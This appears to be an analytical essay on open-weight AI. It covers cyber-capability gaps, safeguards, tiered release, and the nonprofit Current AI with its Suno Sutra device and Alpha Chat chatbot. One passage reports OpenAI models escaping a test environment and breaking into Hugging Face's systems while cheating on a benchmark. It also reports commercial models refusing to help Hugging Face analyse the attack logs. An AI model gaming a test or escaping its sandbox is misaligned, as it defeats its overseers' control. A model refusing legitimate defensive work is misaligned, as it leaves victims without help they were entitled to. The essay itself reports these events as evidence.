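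The comparison with closed models should also consider what their safeguards prevent. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests and never got past Claude's. Anthropic was assessing a competitor's model, but AISI had already found that safeguards hardly impeded its own tests of earlier open models. Those models were also cheap to run. A long attempt at breaking into a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

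Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before the updated browser reaches everyone, which leaves a known gap. In a further experiment, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to build working attacks within that gap. Skilled people can do this too, but the model makes it faster and cheaper, and more people could try it.

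In favour of openness, François and colleagues cite the US government's cybersecurity agency, which reported a general consensus among security specialists that publishing their tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway. The precedent is relevant, but it applies less well to a model that can plan and carry out much of an attack itself, because a traditional tool still requires someone who knows how to use it.

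Closed models can cause harm too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. No restriction on open weights would have prevented this. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because the material looked like a security risk. Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead.

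The break-in is good evidence that closed models aren't necessarily safe. It also shows that safeguards can obstruct the victim of an attack, which is a drawback of relying on closed models. But the break-in doesn't show that publishing the attacking models would have been safer. OpenAI could stop its own models and change how it tested them, but it couldn't have done that with copies run by other people.

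### Whether safeguards around the model are enough

A well-meaning company can do a great deal to make its AI assistant safer. The supermarket can filter what customers ask, limit the assistant to food and check its conversations for problems. It needs to repeat its safety tests after adapting the model to cover Lebanese dishes, because Özcan and colleagues report that developers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

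Any remaining protection against someone who means harm has to come from the model itself or from the places an attacker might target. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. This is more promising than teaching a model to refuse, because it leaves less ability to misuse, but it also gives defenders a less capable tool. Researchers are working on safeguards that are hard to remove and on ways to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. Özcan and colleagues think both deserve more funding, but acknowledge criticism that these methods can damage useful abilities or fail against a persistent attacker.

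Protecting the targets means, for example, stronger security at power stations and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. François and colleagues were right that safety depends on the setting, but for powerful models the setting includes hospitals and power grids whose operators never chose to use AI. The developer of an open model cannot protect them on its own.

### How much time defenders have

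AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. It gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. It also tested models in a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because that test used fewer simulations. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

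Other measurements make open models look further behind. Epoch AI's index of cyber ability puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In the July assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A difference in scores doesn't translate directly into months, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

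The lag matters more as closed models improve. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

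AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore don't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But the missing safeguards are a weaker caveat for open models, since an attacker with the weights may face no safeguards either.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could match it between March and June 2027. This projection rests on a short record, and AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

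A few months can be valuable. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But someone has to write each fix, distribute it and persuade people to install it. A large technology company may manage this in a few months, while a hospital with old equipment probably won't. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the December results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The extra time helps even less against biological threats, because a software update can't make people less vulnerable to them.

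### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a middle course in *Beyond the Binary*. They would base how widely a developer releases a model on the evidence that it is safe. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model crossed a defined danger threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers would have to be vetted before they could download it, much as they must apply for access to the medical records in UK Biobank. Everyone else could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

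Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. At present each company decides for itself. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which said in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might aid weapons development, with DeepSeek, which published, with few restrictions, a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so without a common test outsiders could not tell whether the two models were equally dangerous.

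The proposal sensibly leaves small community models alone while accounting for irreversible risks. But its middle tier is fragile, because a single vetted researcher could make a restricted release public by leaking the weights. The proposal also needs countries to cooperate. If American and European developers hold back a model and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one, attackers can download the Chinese model. Amodei's plan for mandatory tests has the same problem, and he says even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part.

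Tiers would also frustrate some of the people who most want openness. A government that hopes to run a leading model without depending on a foreign company would need permission to download it, and whoever ran the vetting could refuse.

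## Current AI and the attempt to build a public alternative

The nonprofit Current AI aims to create a "public option", meaning free AI for anyone to use alongside commercial products. According to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, Bdeir argues that AI will change every aspect of everyone's life, so "there has to be a public alternative", free to all like the World Wide Web. She hopes to win backers for Current AI, including governments that fear losing access to foreign AI.

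The web was much cheaper to give away than AI is. CERN, the physics laboratory where the web began, gave up its rights to the software in 1993, and anyone with an ordinary computer could then put up a page. A chatbot uses processor time for every reply, and somebody has to pay for that time. The web's openness also didn't stop a few companies from dominating search and social media.

### Sovereignty without a national programme

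Bdeir's pitch to governments puts resilience and sovereignty ahead of safety, an approach she likens to selling "the medicine with the sugar". In Graham's transcript, she adds that Current AI is trying to get governments to invest in openness for this reason.

Martin Tisné, who chairs Current AI, makes the case at greater length in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026). He argues that only the United States and China can hope to control the whole AI stack, and that other countries would waste money trying. He therefore defines sovereignty as resilience, not ownership. A country is fragile if a few suppliers can decide what happens to its AI, and becomes more resilient as more of the stack is open.

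A national AI programme tries to build chips, data centres and models at home. Tisné instead wants countries such as France, India, Nigeria and Morocco to share one open stack and adapt it to their own needs. Each government would decide which parts it must own, which it can safely buy from abroad and which it should share. A health ministry might keep patient records in the country but use the same model as its neighbours.

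This works better for model weights than for chips, since a country with an open chip design still needs a factory to make the chips. Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who organised the February 2026 AI summit in Delhi, said there that India has the data centres, models and applications but may need five to ten years to get a chip factory. Until then, he said, sovereignty means choosing which chips to buy without someone else setting conditions. His remarks appear in *Inclusive AI* (2026), Digital Watch's transcript of a summit session.

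Tisné also thinks models are becoming commodities, so that for most public uses it matters little who made them. He accepts that the most capable models differ in important ways. Those differences may not matter to a farming advice service, but they would matter to a ministry defending its networks against attacks that the newest models can carry out.

### Money pledged and money spent

Current AI launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which the organisers of the second Columbia Convening had hoped to influence. The French government put in €100 million, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce joined it. By July 2026 total commitments had passed $400 million.

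The much larger $2.5 billion figure is a target for the next five years. EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, wrote that Current AI "is mobilizing" this sum, which readers could easily have taken to mean that Current AI already had the money.

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, giving $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the funding committed to it, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Its total spending must be higher, because it also employs engineers and builds products, but The Next Web gives no figure. There was no obvious sign of a second round by early December.

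Bdeir calls the strategy "fund, build, bridge". Current AI funds other people's projects, builds technology with partners and releases it for public use, and tries to unite the people involved in a movement. The first grants support datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools for Indigenous communities in the Amazon, and tools for auditing AI systems. Bdeir says her experience with the iftar flyer led to a grant programme for preserving culture.

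Bdeir describes Current AI as a technology company, a philanthropy and a government body at once, and admits that this makes it complicated to run. But she thinks the speed of AI has helped by forcing governments to move faster.

### Suno Sutra

The first product was Suno Sutra, a handheld device that answers spoken questions in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI built the prototype in about six weeks with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, and showed it in Delhi on 20 February 2026. The demonstration application was for people with impaired vision. Someone presses a button and asks about their surroundings, and the device then works through five steps:

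1. A speech recognition model turns the question into text.
2. A translation model puts the text into English.
3. A large language model looks at a picture from the device's camera and writes an answer in English.
4. The translation model puts the answer into the user's language.
5. A speech model reads it aloud.

The presenters asked the prototype in English what was on the table, and it correctly identified Twix, Milky Way and KitKat. They also asked it questions in Hindi.

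Bhashini's engineers quantised the models to fit everything on a small device, which means they stored the weights less precisely to save memory. This normally makes a model less accurate. Shalindra Pal Singh of Bhashini said they had avoided any loss of accuracy, but gave no measurements.

The demonstration showed that a useful AI system can run without a signal and that a user's questions can stay on the device. It was less convincing on whether such a system can reflect a user's culture, because the language model receives the question in English and answers from what it learned in training. Abhishek Singh described a film in which a young woman in rural India labels pictures for an American company. She marks an insect as harmless because she knows it eats only dying leaves, but her manager tells her she is wrong. Even if a device translated her question about the insect perfectly, a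 model without her local knowledge could give the same answer as her manager.

Bdeir chose hardware because she thinks companies gain control there first. Start-ups build on a device such as the iPhone, come to depend on it, and then have to accept its maker's terms. She worries that the same will happen with smart glasses and home robots. Suno Sutra runs on Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for AI. Andrew Tergis, the lead engineer, said the software could run on other platforms, so a manufacturer could change suppliers but would still need one.

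Suno Sutra is a reference design for others to improve, not a finished consumer product. In June 2026, its makers and the Indian organisation Kalpa Impact opened a competition to find uses for it, according to The Tribune's *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA*. Twenty teams will receive developer kits, and the winners can earn up to 8 million rupees and a chance to work with government departments. The organisers did not say how many devices are in use. Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said in Delhi that its models run about 15 million times a day, but that figure does not measure demand for an offline device because those models run on central servers with 200 processors.

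### Alpha Chat

Current AI launched its chatbot, Alpha Chat, in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks from open-source components. Each contributed a part, such as safety tools or computing power. Alpha Chat is the first result of AI Potluck, a 12-month project to build an easy-to-use product that no single company or country owns.

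Current AI's chatbot is built on Apertus, whose developers published its training data and code as well as its weights. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, Current AI chose it after comparing open-weight models. The listed criteria were the reliability of the model's provenance, its openness, its governance and its range of languages, but not its performance. When Apertus came out in 2025, Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* rated it comparable to Meta's Llama 3, released the year before.

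Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent, lets them delete all their data with one click, and displays each tool the system uses during a conversation. Most commercial chatbots could offer the same features without publishing any weights. The tool display can help users find out whether, for example, a search went wrong, but it cannot show why the model chose one answer over another.

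Bdeir called the seven-week build "proof that we can do ambitious things if we collaborate". It is good evidence that a small group can now make a working chatbot quickly from open components, but it doesn't show whether people would choose that chatbot over a commercial one. EPFL described the July version as experimental and gave no user numbers or test results. A second version has followed, which AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* advertises with the words "Your language. Your data. Your rules." Usage figures and independent evaluations are hard to find for either Alpha Chat or Suno Sutra.

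There is better evidence that Apertus is useful for narrower jobs. The Basel news outlet Bajour runs it on local machines to prepare political news and search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, and neither task requires Alpha Chat.

Both products also draw on national programmes, which complicates Tisné's contrast with them. Suno Sutra relies on models from an Indian government programme, and EPFL calls Apertus "Switzerland's sovereign large language model". Current AI has combined and shared what these programmes produced, so its shared stack still needs some countries to pay for models and give them away. It has a similar arrangement with a private partner, the Japanese company Sakana AI, to build an open stack for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries.

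### Consent over language data

Bdeir has a personal reason for caring about language. She said in Delhi that members of her family speak Arabic but write to one another in English, because voice recognition in Arabic was never good enough. Large technology companies are now adding more languages, but she objects that they do so "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context".

Her example is the Bible, which missionaries translated into some Indigenous languages. These translations became training data before the communities had agreed. Where little else exists in writing, a Bible may be the easiest text to collect. Even if its publisher gives permission, the people who speak the language may have had no say. A model trained mainly on scripture would probably also sound strange in conversation.

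Publishing the data openly does not solve this and can make it worse. Under a standard open licence, anyone, including the companies Bdeir criticises, can use a collection of recordings. A community that later changes its mind also has no simple way to remove its recordings from a finished model, let alone from copies that others have downloaded.

Tisné suggested in Delhi that developers could open the software and models while communities keep tighter control of the data. But a model's weights contain some of what it learned from the data, so a community would also have to agree to the release of the weights. Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy, saw a conflict between artists who want payment or the right to refuse and cultures that want AI to represent them. She proposed letting living artists opt out and using historical material more freely, but said she had no full solution.

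The Amazon grantee's tools keep Indigenous data inside the territory. This makes it harder for an outside company to copy the data, but the community still has to decide who can give permission on its behalf and what happens when members disagree. Bdeir acknowledges that none of the grantees has fully worked out who owns the data. She sees progress in their making the question part of their projects, which seems reasonable given that they received funding only in June.

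### Small sums and commercial funders

Even if Current AI raises all $2.5 billion, it will have about $500 million a year, far less than each of the largest technology companies invests in AI. When an interviewer asked whether $3.2 million in grants could make a difference, Bdeir replied that "scale is not always the measure" and called that way of thinking "the Big Tech paradigm".

That is a good answer for the grants. A community archive in the Amazon does not need a billion dollars, and a small dataset can be valuable if nobody else would pay for it. The answer is less convincing for a free chatbot open to anyone in the world, because the cost of running one grows as more people use it. Bdeir herself said in Delhi that the dominant AI companies have such financial scale and ambition that "if we don't match it, we don't really have a chance", and she gave this as the reason for creating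 Current AI, according to Digital Watch's transcript.

Some of Current AI's money comes from companies that sell AI, including Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, and Salesforce, which builds AI into its business software. Bdeir points out that they are "not investors, they're funders", so they do not expect a financial return. This removes the pressure to make a profit, but funders can still have influence because they can decide not to give again. They may also benefit without interfering. For example, if Current AI's grantees publish better data for African languages, Google can use it too, unless the licence forbids it.

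Technology companies' money is hard to avoid in this field. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, for example, runs a programme of open language data and tools with Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google's charitable arm. France provides roughly a quarter of the money committed to Current AI, which gives Current AI some independence from the companies. A published breakdown of the rest would make it easier to judge how independent it is.

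### Whether openness disperses power

A public alternative with no commercial funders would still have to buy chips. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argues in *Open Source* (2026) that for this reason open AI cannot do what its supporters promise. The AI Now Institute published the interview shortly before the Delhi summit.

In software, she says, "open source" meant precise licences and practices that arguably did decentralise power. From 2023, people applied the term to AI and assumed the same benefits would follow, which she calls "narrative arbitrage". But concentrated data and the computing power to process it set the current wave of AI apart, and someone who downloads a model has neither. The large companies also keep their economies of scale, existing customers and ability to set the standards that everyone else builds on.

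Whittaker thinks countries outside the United States and China are right to be anxious about this. But she complains that openness reassures them without giving them the independence they want, and distracts them from measures that might provide it. The supermarket with the cooking assistant can keep its customers' questions private by downloading a model, but it still has to buy or rent advanced chips from a handful of suppliers, and it reaches most shoppers through app stores that Apple and Google control.

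She thinks open models are useful because people can run them on their own premises, adapt them, or examine and extend their training data. Signal uses a small open model to find faces in photos so that people can blur them, and the photos never leave the phone. She regards openness as the minimum for trustworthy technology because it lets outsiders check whether the code does what its makers say.

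The evidence mostly supports her on computing power, and the 2024 framework paper had already conceded the point. But Tisné's argument for resilience doesn't require power to be dispersed. A ministry that has a model's weights and enough computers is harder to cut off, even if Nvidia remains just as powerful. That protection weakens once the ministry needs new chips or a more capable model.

Whittaker also says that large language models are too big to run on a user's device. Suno Sutra is a partial counterexample, although it runs on specialised hardware instead of an ordinary phone and its makers have not shown how accurate it is.

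Bdeir came closest to addressing the need for computing power at the launch of that device, when she imagined linking several of them into a network that could run a larger model, or building a stationary version with a solar panel as a tiny data centre. If either worked, a village could run a model without renting anyone's servers. Somebody would still have to train the model, and training Apertus took Switzerland's national supercomputing centre.
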